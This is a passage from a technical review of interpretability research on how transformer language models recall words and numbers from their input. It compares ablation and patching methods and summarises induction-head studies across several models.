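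In general, the other tokens seem to hold something closer to directions for finding the name than a copy of it. He and colleagues tested the simpler explanation, that these tokens store copies, by blocking the answer position's attention to the name and leaving its attention to the other tokens intact. Almost all the answers were wrong. Adding a fitting description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" produced more correct answers, though most were still wrong. A false description didn't help, and "a human" made little difference.

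This writing can happen early. On the two difficult kinds of prompt, restoring the other tokens' attention to the name in only layers 5–6, 12–13 or 19–20 substantially improved exact copying, and layers 5–6 worked best overall. Yet blocking attention to the name in any eight-layer window in the first half of the model had done little damage, probably because the writing can happen at several depths and blocking one leaves the others. So a layer can contribute to recall even if the model recalls well without it.

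Recalling the noun lists probably depends more on the early layers than answering these prompts does. To answer the question about the friend, the model has to find the only name in the text. To predict "muscle" after the second "county", it has to find the word that followed the first "county", so an earlier layer must already have recorded at "muscle" that the previous word was "county". Late layers therefore can't be expected to recall a list verbatim by themselves.

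### Reciting training text is a different test

A study with a similar method also points to late layers, but for a different kind of memory. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) studied how models recite passages from their training text. They gave GPT-Neo models the first 150 tokens of each passage and checked whether the models produced the next 50 exactly. For Pythia models, the prompt and the continuation were 32 tokens each. This tests memory in the weights because the words to recall are not in the input, although the model still has to read the opening to know which passage to continue.

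They disabled attention in one layer at a time by making every token attend only to itself, so that $a_{ii} = 1$ and all other weights are zero. Each head then passes on the token's own value vector and adds no information from other tokens. They call this short-circuiting. They argue that replacing the attention output with zeros could make the model produce gibberish, because later layers would receive vectors unlike any in training.

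Disabling attention in a late layer greatly reduced recitation but did little harm to scores on tests of reasoning and language understanding. Disabling it in an early layer reduced both recitation and test scores. Menta and colleagues conclude that recitation depends mainly on attention in the later layers, while the earlier layers are crucial for general ability.

There is a less interesting reason why early layers might look more important: damage there passes through more layers before it reaches the output. The paper's own mathematics allows for this. For a single layer, it bounds the change in the last token's vector by

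$$(1 + \lVert W \rVert)\, M\, (1 - \alpha) + \text{error}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight that the token already gave to itself, $M$ is the largest distance between its vector and another token's, and $W$ is a linear approximation of the MLP. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, short-circuiting changes little because the token was already attending mostly to itself. In the next layer, the bound grows by a factor of $(1 + \lVert W' \rVert)(1 + \alpha')$, where $W'$ and $\alpha'$ are that layer's values. These are upper limits, so they show that the damage can grow but don't prove that it does.

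Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. A model that gets each token right with 98% probability will produce 50 correct tokens in a row only about 36% of the time. A late layer could therefore matter for recitation without containing much of the memorised text.

Menta and colleagues found the most damage in the first half of the model, where He and colleagues found almost no effect. The results don't conflict, because the interventions were different. Menta and colleagues short-circuited layers, which cuts off every token from every other token in that layer, while He and colleagues cut only the attention to a name and left the other weights unchanged. The narrower intervention is better evidence about where a model reads a particular item.

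### Heads that cancel out

Even a perfectly clean experiment on a whole layer measures only the combined effect of its heads. Suppose that one head in a layer adds 4 to the logit of "muscle", another subtracts 3, and the other ten add nothing. Counting only these direct contributions, removing the layer lowers the logit by 1, which divides the odds of "muscle" by about 2.7. The layer looks like a minor contributor. Removing the first head alone would divide the odds by about 55, and removing the second alone would multiply them by about 20. (In practice, later layers may also compensate for some of the loss.)

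Something like this may have happened in Jamba. When Michalak and Abreu kept only 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer, the model scored two to three points lower on GLUE than with no attention at all. They suspect that their method kept some of the wrong heads, which added noise or misleading information. They describe retrieval with 5 heads on the needle test as near-perfect, but Michalak's thesis reports a 16.4% loss.

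The heads counted in "5 of 32" or "2 of 10" can differ from one text to the next, because the program chooses which heads to keep while the model is running. It keeps those whose attention weights have the lowest entropy. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and a head that spreads its weight evenly over 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10 bits.

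## What exactly is removed when one head is ablated?

Ablating one head at a time avoids the problem of heads cancelling each other out within a layer, but the experimenter still has to decide what to replace the head's output with, and that choice can make the same head look essential or nearly useless. Menta and colleagues avoided zeros because they may give later layers vectors unlike any in training.

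### Zero, mean and resampled outputs

Let $o(x)$ be the vector that a head adds to the residual stream at some position when the model reads the text $x$. An ablation runs the model on $x$ again but adds a different vector, $a$. Three choices are common:

- Zero ablation uses $a = 0$, so the head adds nothing.
- Mean ablation uses $a = \mathbb{E}[o(x')]$, the head's average output over many texts $x'$.
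- Resample ablation uses $a = o(x')$, the head's output on one other text.

Take an invented head that adds 3 to the logit of "muscle" when the model reaches the second "county" in a repeated list. Its average output on ordinary text would add 1 to that logit, and its output on a story with an unrelated list would subtract 0.5. If the intact model gives "muscle" a probability of 85%, the three ablations have these effects:

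| Replacement | Contribution left | Logit removed | Odds divided by | Probability of "muscle" | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3 | 0 | 1 | 85% | 0.23 |
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 20 | 22% | 2.2 |
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 43% | 1.2 |
| Resampled | −0.5 | 3.5 | 33 | 15% | 2.8 |

(The table counts only the head's direct contribution to this logit and assumes that the other logits stay the same.)

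All three results are valid because each method measures the effect of a different change. Zero ablation measures what happens if the head adds nothing, mean ablation measures what happens if it adds the same output for every text, and resample ablation measures what happens if it adds the output it would produce for a different story.

A head's average output isn't close to zero because the softmax makes its attention weights add up to one, so a head that finds no match still has to attend to something and copy it forward. If its output tends to raise the logits of nouns in general, the rest of the model was trained with that tendency present. Mean ablation preserves this tendency, which zero ablation would remove.

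The mean also depends on which texts the experimenter averages over. An average over noun-list stories keeps whatever the head does on every such story, while an average over news articles might not. The choice between one average over all positions and a separate average for each position also matters, because a head may behave differently in the story and in the list.

With resampling, the result depends on which replacement text is drawn. Suppose half the texts give a contribution of −0.5 and the other half 2.5. The average is still 1, so resampling removes 2 from the logit on average, as mean ablation does. But the surprisal of "muscle" averages about 1.6 bits, compared with 1.2 for mean ablation, because a contribution of −0.5 raises it to 2.8 bits, while a contribution of 2.5 lowers it only to 0.37.

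An experimenter can also weaken the head by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1, with 0 being equivalent to zero ablation.

### Choosing the replacement by optimisation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt a model. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the head supplied about the text. "Spoofing" is the harm the replacement itself does, which may make the model treat the text as if it were a different text or put the model in a state that no training text produced. In the example, the last 0.5 that resampling removes comes from spoofing, because the pasted output itself lowers the logit of "muscle".

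To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation. It replaces the head's output with whichever constant vector does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with $a$ in place of the head's output, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so the search for it starts from the mean output and improves it by gradient descent.

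Optimal ablation can't do more damage on average than zero, mean or resample ablation, provided the true optimum is found. Let $g(a)$ be the average damage when the replacement is $a$, and let $a^*$ be the value that minimizes $g$. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular $a$, so their average damage is at least $g(a^*)$. Resample ablation uses many values of $a$, each of which does at least that much damage on average, so its overall average is also at least $g(a^*)$.

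Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation.

They also tried counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with other names. For the noun lists, this would be the same story with a different first list. Counterfactual ablation removes the names but keeps most of what the two prompts share, so it disrupts the model less. Optimal ablation came close to it in the size of the damage (a median of 88.9%) and ranked the components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.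 The ranking may matter more than the size of the damage to a researcher looking for the heads behind recall, because it determines which heads get further study.

Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from the other constants to spoofing, because $a^*$ contains no information about the individual text. But $a^*$ can still contain information about what all the texts have in common. Suppose a head signals that a list is repeating. If every story in the experiment has a repeated list, $a^*$ could leave this signal on, as could the mean over the same stories, and the head would look unnecessary. Including stories with new lists would prevent this, since a constant signal would then often be wrong.

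*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, uses a slightly different version, choosing the vector that best predicts the correct next tokens rather than the one that best preserves the intact model's predictions. It trains the vector for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate validation texts has not improved for 150 steps. Separate validation texts would be important for noun lists, because Armeni and colleagues' 230 lists contain at most 230 different nouns, and a vector trained on them could learn to raise the logits of just those nouns.

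### Uniform attention, and three descriptions of one method

The methods so far replace a head's output. An experimenter can also keep the head's value and output matrices and change only where it attends. With uniform attention, every available position gets the same weight. Counting positions from one,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{i} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

At position 100, each token gets a weight of 1%. The head can no longer pick out "muscle", but its output still depends on the text, because it is the average of all the value vectors so far. Little information about word order survives, as with the evenly weighted needle in section 3. Li and Janson would call this a partial ablation. Counterfactual ablation and adding random noise to a head's output are also partial in their sense.

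Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, use uniform attention but call it mean ablation. They trained small transformers without MLPs to continue arithmetic sequences, then checked whether the models still predicted the right number when some of the earlier numbers were wrong. Setting 4, 6 or all 8 heads of a layer to uniform attention left accuracy, averaged over the layers, close to normal. They conclude that the ability to handle these errors doesn't depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because heads set to uniform attention still pass on an average of the context, and averaging accuracy over layers can hide a large loss in one layer.

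Other descriptions are harder to interpret. Three papers on induction heads cite the same source for their approach, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) by Crosbie and Shutova, but describe what they do differently:

- Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, set the attention scores to zero.
- Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, set the scores to minus infinity for "zero ablation" and to their mean for "mean ablation".
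- Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, set the attention weights to zero.

(Doan and colleagues cite the source for their tasks and for how they identify the heads, rather than for the ablation itself.)

Scores go into the softmax and weights come out. The difference is easy to see with the three-position example from section 1, where the scores are 5, 1 and 1:

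| Operation | Resulting weights | What the head adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | Mostly the value of the first token |
| Scores set to 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | The average of the values |
| Scores set to their mean, 7/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | The average of the values |
| Weights set to 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing |
| Scores set to −∞ | 0/0, undefined | Depends on the code |
| Scores set to −1,000,000,000 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | The average of the values |

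Setting a head's attention weights to zero makes its output zero, but setting its scores to zero gives every position the same weight, because $e^0 = 1$. If all the scores are minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero. Some programs then return an error value that spreads through the rest of the model, while others replace it with zeros, which makes the head's output zero. Programs that replace every score with the same very large negative number instead of minus infinity produce uniform attention, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

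"Zero ablation" in the 2026 paper could mean that the head outputs nothing or that it attends uniformly. "Mean ablation" is also ambiguous. Replacing every score with the same mean makes attention uniform, but replacing each score with its own average over many texts preserves any general tendency to attend to certain positions, such as the previous token.

It also matters whether the scores are set to zero before or after masking. A language model normally prevents a head from attending to later words by setting their scores to minus infinity. If the experimenter's code then sets all the scores to zero, it undoes this masking, and the head can attend to the noun that the model is supposed to predict. A simple check is to print the head's weights and output after the ablation.

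Minus infinity works well for blocking only some positions. In word-sequence tasks, Crosbie and Shutova used it to stop each token from attending to tokens that had directly followed an earlier token of the same category. Blocking this pattern in 1% of InternLM2-20B's induction heads caused a decline within 4.1% of the one from ablating those heads completely. The difference was larger with 3% of the heads. Blocking gives more specific evidence than full ablation because it links the damage to where the heads attend. But the blocked position's weight moves to the remaining positions. If the first position in the table is blocked, the other two get weights of one half each, and the head copies their values instead.

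### Effects on later heads

A head's output can change later heads in two ways. It can alter the values they copy, or it can alter their queries and keys and so change where they attend. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, describe an ablation that allows only the first:

1. They run the intact model and record the attention weights of every head.
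2. They run it again on the same text with the chosen head's output set to zero, and make the other heads use the recorded weights.

In the second run, a later head computes

$$z'_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v'_j$$

where the weights $a_{ij}$ come from the intact run and the values $v'_j$ from the ablated one. Aoyama and Wilcox call this pattern-preserving ablation, and call the ordinary kind full ablation.

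Full ablation and pattern-preserving ablation could give opposite results for recall. In the two-head example from section 1, full ablation of the earlier head, a previous-token head, removes the mark on "muscle" and recall fails. With pattern-preserving ablation, the later head keeps attending to "muscle" because its attention weights are fixed. Recall may then barely change, which would make the previous-token head look unimportant even though the intact model needs it.

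Aoyama and Wilcox report that both methods gave similar results. However, they measured how well a model's surprisal predicts human reading times, so this is weak evidence that the methods would agree in studies of recall. The other method is still useful alongside full ablation. If recall fails only under full ablation, the head probably matters because it directs where other heads attend.

Path patching is more selective. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described it in a 2023 paper, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. Instead of replacing a head's output for the whole model, the experimenter replaces it only in what one later component receives. Because the residual stream is a sum, this takes one subtraction and one addition. The later component gets

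$$x_{\text{in}} - o(x) + o(x')$$

while everything else still receives $x_{\text{in}}$. Li and Janson treat each such connection as an edge in a graph, with separate edges for the different inputs of the receiving component. This makes it possible to change only the keys of a later head and leave its queries and values alone. If changing the previous-token head's contribution to those keys is enough to break recall, there is good evidence for how the two heads work together.

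The drawback is that there are many more connections than heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and three times as many connections if you count queries, keys and values separately. The invented example at the start of this section corresponds to only the direct connection from the head to the logits.

### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Resample ablation is a special case that measures how much recall the model loses. The sufficiency test in section 1 does the reverse. It copies the head's output from the original story into a run on the story with the unrelated list and measures how much recall returns. For the invented head, this would directly add 3.5 to the logit of "muscle".

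Researchers often express the result as a share of the gap between the two runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{unrelated}}}{\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

If the logit $\ell$ of "muscle" is 12 in the original story and 5 in the other, and the patch raises it to 8.5 in the other story, the recovery is 50%.

Both vectors in a patching experiment come from real texts, so one objection to zero ablation doesn't apply. The combination may still be unusual, because the rest of the model is processing a different story. The two texts also have to line up token by token. Garg and Beck could patch pretrained models only when they had replaced or misspelled words, because deleting or inserting words shifted everything after them. Each new noun in the noun lists should therefore have as many tokens as the one it replaces.

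Patching can also copy the whole residual stream at chosen positions, which shows where information is at each depth. In the first layer of Garg and Beck's ten-layer model, restoring the correct vectors at the positions with wrong numbers had about 20 times the effect, per position, of restoring them at other positions. By the fourth or fifth layer, the other positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. The same method could help distinguish writing from reading in a recall task, since it would show at which layer the information about a noun leaves the noun's position.

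### At which positions, and for how many heads?

A head produces an output at every position, so researchers can ablate it at all positions or only some. Ablating it only at the second "county" tests whether it helps the model read, but would not affect what a previous-token head had already written at the first "muscle". Ablating it everywhere disrupts both reading and writing, and may also damage the model's processing of the story in between. When researchers measure surprisal over a whole repeated list, nearly every noun is both a cue for the next word and a word to predict, so ablating "only the last position" has to mean ablating at each noun in turn or across the whole second list.

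Newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.2-1B has 32 query heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. In Gemma-2-2B two heads share a set, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B six do. Removing a key or value vector therefore affects every head that shares it. To ablate a single head, the experimenter has to act on something that head doesn't share, such as its attention weights or its own part of the output matrix.

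*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) ablates a query head by setting its part of the output matrix to zero. The model uses the same matrix at every position, so this removes the head's output throughout the text.

### Three models that copy numbers

Liu's May 2026 study applied several of these methods to the instruction-tuned versions of the same three models. Each model received a worked solution to a school maths problem, followed by a marker for the final answer, and had to supply the answer. Liu used problems that the models had solved correctly on their own.

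Qwen and Llama mostly copied the answer. When Liu changed every number in the solution except the correct answer, both models still got at least 99% of the problems right. When Liu changed the answer too, they got 8% and 12% right. If the solution ended with an extra sentence giving a wrong answer, they repeated the wrong number 87 to 95% of the time. Gemma also depended on the correct answer being present, but it copied a wrong one much less often, only 12 to 19% of the time on the problems where it handled the format reliably.

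This is verbatim retrieval from the input, but it differs from recalling a noun list. The model needs the last number that the text presents as an answer, and it can't use an earlier occurrence of the marker to find which word came next.

Liu ranked heads for ablation by how much they attended from the end of the prompt to the correct answer, then tested them on separate problems. Five randomly chosen heads served as a control.

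| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 99.0% | 69.7% | 100% |
| After zeroing the top five heads | 79.0% | 64.8% | 100% |
| After zeroing five random heads | 99.0% | 70.9% | 100% |
| Largest drop from zeroing one head, in points | 0 | 19.4 | 0 |
| Largest reported drop with mean ablation, in points | 6.5 | 52 | 33.5 |

Liu calls Llama's profile localised because removing five heads in layers 10 to 15 lowered its score by 20 points, and none of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect. Removing any single head made no difference, so testing heads one at a time would have missed these five. After the ablation, 14 of Llama's 21 wrong answers were two or three times the correct number, and none was an exact copy. Liu concludes that the model had switched from copying to calculating. This is plausible, but 21 errors are a small sample.

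Mean ablation, however, never lowered Llama's score by more than 6.5 points. Much of the damage from zero ablation may therefore come from losing the heads' usual output rather than what they had read in this particular solution. The five heads seem to contribute to copying, but the 20 points are probably an overestimate of their contribution.

The disagreement is more extreme for Gemma. Zeroing one head, L14H4, lowered accuracy by 19.4 points, while replacing its output with the mean lowered it by 0.5. This head is also not among the five that attended most to the answer. Liu describes Gemma's profile as concentrated but compensable, meaning that the rest of the model can make up for the loss. But the mean output itself might make up for it. If later layers rely on something that L14H4 adds to every text, mean ablation preserves it and zero ablation removes it, so other heads wouldn't need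 to compensate under mean ablation. L14H4 would then be important for running the model but have almost no effect on which number the model copies.

Groups of heads do matter in Gemma, since mean ablation of 20 heads lowered its accuracy by 52 points. Liu reports that zeroing five heads is enough to halve Gemma's accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the drop of only 4.9 points from zeroing the top five. The two figures may come from different rankings of the heads.

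Qwen's performance depends on many heads, and removing only the top five had no effect. In a larger test, it still answered 85.5% of the problems correctly with its top 14 heads zeroed, but 67.5% with 15 and only 22% with 20. Zeroing 20 heads lowered accuracy by 77.5 points, while replacing their outputs with the mean lowered it by 33.5.

Liu also tried activation patching on Qwen. Shuffling the steps of the solution lowered its accuracy to 69.3%, and pasting in the outputs of 20 heads from the unshuffled run raised it to 88%, recovering 61% of the lost accuracy. Only 6 of these heads were among the 20 that attended most to the answer. The two rankings could both be right, because patching finds heads whose output changes when the steps are out of order and would miss a head that copies the answer equally well in both runs.

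## Does recall of word order depend on induction heads?

Researchers can test heads one at a time to see which ones matter, or use a theory of how the model recalls a list to pick likely heads in advance. The leading theory of recall in order is the induction circuit, in which two heads in different layers work together to find the word that followed the current word the last time it appeared and predict it again. In small GPT-2 models, removing the heads that complete this circuit eliminated the preference for the next word in a list. It also removed much of this preference in most of the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had it, although removing other heads sometimes did as much damage.

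### Two heads and a list of nouns

Suppose the list is "county muscle vapor", without commas for now, and the model has just reached the second "county".

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has attended from each noun to the one before it and written a mark into the residual stream. The vector at the first "muscle" now contains the information "preceded by county", and the vector at "vapor" contains "preceded by muscle".
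2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "county" forms a query that matches the mark "preceded by county". The best match is the key at the first "muscle".
3. The induction head copies the value vector from "muscle", which raises the logit of "muscle". Once "muscle" has appeared, the same search leads to "vapor".

Let $W_V^p$ and $W_O^p$ be the previous-token head's value and output matrices, and let the first "muscle" be at position $j$. Leaving out what other components add, the induction head's key there is

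$$k_j = (x_j + x_{j-1} W_V^p W_O^p)\, W_K$$

The score from the second "county", at position $i$, then includes the term

$$x_i\, W_Q W_K^\top (x_{j-1} W_V^p W_O^p)^\top$$

This term compares the current token with the token before "muscle", and training makes it large when they are the same.

Elhage and colleagues described the induction head circuit in December 2021, in very small models without MLPs. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) read the circuit directly from the weights of a two-layer model with one head per layer. They had trained the model to supply the label for an item after seeing a series of items and labels. In the first layer, each position attended to the one before it, which marked each label with the item it followed. In the second, the repeated item attended to the label with the matching mark. They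 point out that a single layer can't do this, because the label and the repeated item have nothing in common until the first head writes the mark.

They also proved that in a simplified version of the model, under idealised training, only 19 numbers can change, however large the model is. Three of them accounted for nearly all of the circuit's behaviour, one for each step: attending to the previous token, matching the mark and outputting the copied label. Training these three alone produced the circuit slightly faster. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this circuit, but because the task required nothing else, it is not evidence that large models recall lists this way.

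Commas make a real noun list harder to recall in order than this description suggests. In "county, muscle, vapor", a comma comes right before both "muscle" and "vapor", so a head that matches only the current token would match both nouns equally after the second "county,". To predict "muscle", the model also has to use the token before the comma. It could do this with previous-token heads in two successive layers, where the first copies "county" to the comma and the second copies it from there to "muscle", though there are other ways. Most of the experiments below avoid the problem by using lists of single tokens with nothing between them.

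### Scoring a head

Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads also matter in large models, and for learning from context in general. They acknowledged that earlier work had used the name loosely, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Ablation studies usually use a score to decide which heads count as induction heads.

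In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, their study of April 2026, Bajaj and colleagues gave each model a sequence of $N = 1{,}000$ common tokens twice in a row. A head's induction score is the average attention that tokens in the second copy give to the token that came next in the first copy:

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

If "county" is the first token, it returns at position 1,001, and the formula uses the head's attention weight from there to position 2. The score is 1 for a head that always puts all its weight on the right token, and about 0.0007 for one that spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens so far.

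The score measures where a head attends, so a head can score highly without copying anything useful. Previous-token heads score low even though the circuit needs them, because the score doesn't count attention to the previous token. Removing the highest-scoring heads therefore removes the end of the circuit and leaves its beginning intact. Previous-token heads may also be among the randomly chosen heads used as a control. None of the four ablation studies in this section was designed to remove them.

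### GPT-2 and the word at lag +1

Psychologists study order in memory with free recall, in which people repeat the items of a list in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall one of its neighbours next, more often the following word than the preceding one. In the sequence "county, muscle, vapor", the lag, or distance in the original list, is +1 from "county" to "muscle" and +2 from "county" to "vapor".

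Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, adapted this to language models. They trained networks with GPT-2's architecture on Wikitext-103 and on 1-billion-token and 10-billion-token samples of FineWeb, a collection of web text. They then gave each model 500 frequent tokens in random order, followed by a second copy of the token from the middle of the list, and recorded the probability the model gave each list token of coming next. After about 1,000 training iterations, the probability at lag +1 had risen roughly tenfold.

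To test whether induction heads caused the peak in recall at lag +1, the GPT-2 study disabled every head with a score above 0.01, about 5% of the total. The peak disappeared. Disabling the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect, especially in the models trained on FineWeb. This control is better than a purely random choice because matching the layers rules out depth as an explanation for the difference. The study is therefore good evidence that recall at lag +1 depends on these heads in particular, at least in small models.

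The study also helps explain why Armeni and colleagues found such weak recall in their Wikitext-103 transformer. In GPT-2 small, the average score of the induction heads was 0.0024 after training on Wikitext-103, 0.016 after training on the smaller FineWeb sample and 0.05 after training on the larger one. (These scores aren't comparable with those from the formula above, because Mistry and colleagues divide by a different total.) The FineWeb models were trained for longer, but the averages already differed after 1,000 iterations (0.0012, 0.008 and 0.03), so the kind or variety of text probably matters as well as the length of training.

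A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, so the circuit should also depend on information about position. Mistry and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 small with the position vectors multiplied by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. The version without position vectors had 6 induction heads instead of 20, although it predicted Wikipedia text just as well. Doubling the position vectors also reduced the number of induction heads, to 13, but their scores were higher on average.

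Many of the heads resembled human memory in that they attended to more than the exact next token, and their attention faded over the following two to four tokens. But they showed no similar gradual decline over earlier tokens, whereas people also tend to recall the word before.

### One cue with many successors

With a single repeated token, there is only one successor to recall. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj and colleagues made the cue ambiguous by repeating a token between 3 and 40 times, with random tokens after each occurrence, and then presenting it once more. All seven models gave the successors of the earlier occurrences higher probabilities than the surrounding tokens. Some models favoured successors near the end of the prompt, and others favoured those near the beginning.

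The researchers removed the 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads with the highest induction scores from each of four transformers (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma). For comparison, they removed equal numbers of heads chosen at random from outside the top 100. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, removing the induction heads lowered the average probability of the successors more than removing the random heads did. The three exceptions involved only 1 or 10 heads.

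That count makes the result look stronger than it is. The comparisons aren't independent, since the top 50 heads include the top 10. The effects are also tiny, with a median difference between induction heads and random heads of 0.0035 percentage points. The largest difference was 0.023 points, for Llama with 100 heads removed, where the average probability was around 0.1%. The low probabilities are partly due to the test's design, because a model that spread all its probability evenly over 20 successors would give each only 5%.

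A second experiment in the same study is closer to a noun list with commas. The prompt contained five short episodes, each with a unique first token, a middle token shared by all five, and a unique last token. If each letter stands for a token, the episodes might be BAH, CAF, XAM, GAD and RAP, with 200 random tokens between them. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one episode, such as XA, and the model had to predict M. The shared A plays the same role as the comma, because a head that matches only the current token matches all five episodes equally well.

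Most of the models gave the correct token the highest probability, with smaller peaks for the tokens that completed the other episodes. Removing induction heads often spread the probability more evenly over the five candidates. This suggests that some heads with high induction scores match more than one token, or depend on other heads that do. Removing random heads usually had less effect, but removing 50 or 100 of them sometimes changed the predictions considerably too.

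### The same behaviour without attention

Two of the seven models in *Beyond Semantics*, Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, are state-space models with no attention heads. Like the LSTM in section 2, they carry information forward in a fixed-size state. Each layer computes an update with many separate entries, called channels. Both models also favoured the token that had followed the cue, so a model can have this preference without induction heads. This leaves open whether transformers rely on induction heads for it.

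To see whether a small part of a state-space model was responsible, Bajaj and colleagues ranked the channels by

$$s_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\left| u_c \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial u_c} \right|\right]$$

Here $u_c$ is what channel $c$ adds to the residual stream, and $y$ is the correct next token. The derivative is the rate at which the token's log-probability changes with the channel's output, so $s_c$ estimates how much setting that output to zero would change the log-probability. The table gives the share of the preference for the next token that each model lost when the output was set to zero. A negative number means the preference became stronger.

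| Channels removed | Mamba, highest-ranked | Mamba, random | Falcon-Mamba, highest-ranked | Falcon-Mamba, random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 67.8% | −91.7% | 11.2% | 35.7% |
| 5% | 98.4% | 6.2% | 92.6% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 58.3% | 90.4% | 38.5% |

With 5% of channels removed, the contrast is as clear as any in the transformers. At 1%, it is unreliable, because random channels mattered more than the chosen ones in Falcon-Mamba, and removing them nearly doubled the preference in Mamba. At 10%, removing random channels already did heavy damage.

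The deficits resemble those in transformers, but the researchers chose the channels by how strongly they affected the right answer on the task itself, whereas they chose the attention heads by where they attended. A large effect from the channels is therefore less surprising. The study also groups RecurrentGemma-9B with the state-space models and reports a similar pattern for it, but that model has attention layers as well. Bajaj and colleagues claim only that the channels contribute to the same behaviour as induction heads, not that the two are equivalent.

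### Larger models and 501 tokens

The April 2026 study applied the test with a single repeated token to the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt had 501 tokens. The first 500 were common English words in random order, and the last repeated the word from the middle of the list. Because some words go together regardless of order (a model may well predict "sky" after "blue"), Bajaj and colleagues averaged the results over 5,000 random orders.

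The researchers removed between 1 and 300 heads, starting with those that had the highest induction scores. They also removed random heads from outside the top 300. The table shows the probability of the word at lag +1 with 100 heads removed. The study gives no figures for the intact instruction-tuned models, so for those models the first column shows the result with one random head removed.

| Model | Intact, or nearly so | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
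|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, base | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral, base | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen, base | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma, base | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 4.37% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 0.50% | 0.16% | 1.44% |

A model that guessed evenly among the 500 words would give each one a probability of 0.2%. Even when intact, both versions of Llama and the base version of Mistral are well below this at lag +1, so they had almost no recall there for the removal of heads to reduce. Base Mistral tended to repeat the last word instead. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma provide the best evidence. Removing induction heads cut the probability at lag +1 by a factor of about 3 in Mistral and Gemma and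 about 30 in Qwen, while removing random heads raised it.

Base Gemma had the strongest recall, but removing either induction heads or random heads nearly destroyed it. The difference between the two is clearer when fewer heads are removed. With 20 induction heads removed, the probability was still 5.3%, but with 30 it fell to 0.2%. With 30 random heads removed, it was 2.2%.

Replacing the heads' attention scores with their mean, so that the heads attended evenly to everything, gave a similar pattern with smaller drops.

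Even the intact models' probabilities are far below the roughly 85% that corresponds to GPT-2's recall of noun lists. A single repeated word after 499 others is weak evidence that the whole list will repeat, and the models had no story to suggest that it would. The test therefore measures how readily a model starts to repeat a list. Pythia's improvement from the first noun to the third suggests that a model may still continue the list well once the repetition has started.

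The test also cannot show whether an ablation leaves memory for the words themselves intact. All 500 test words occur in the list, so the test, unlike Armeni and colleagues' stories, has no absent words to compare them with.

### Why did removing random heads help?

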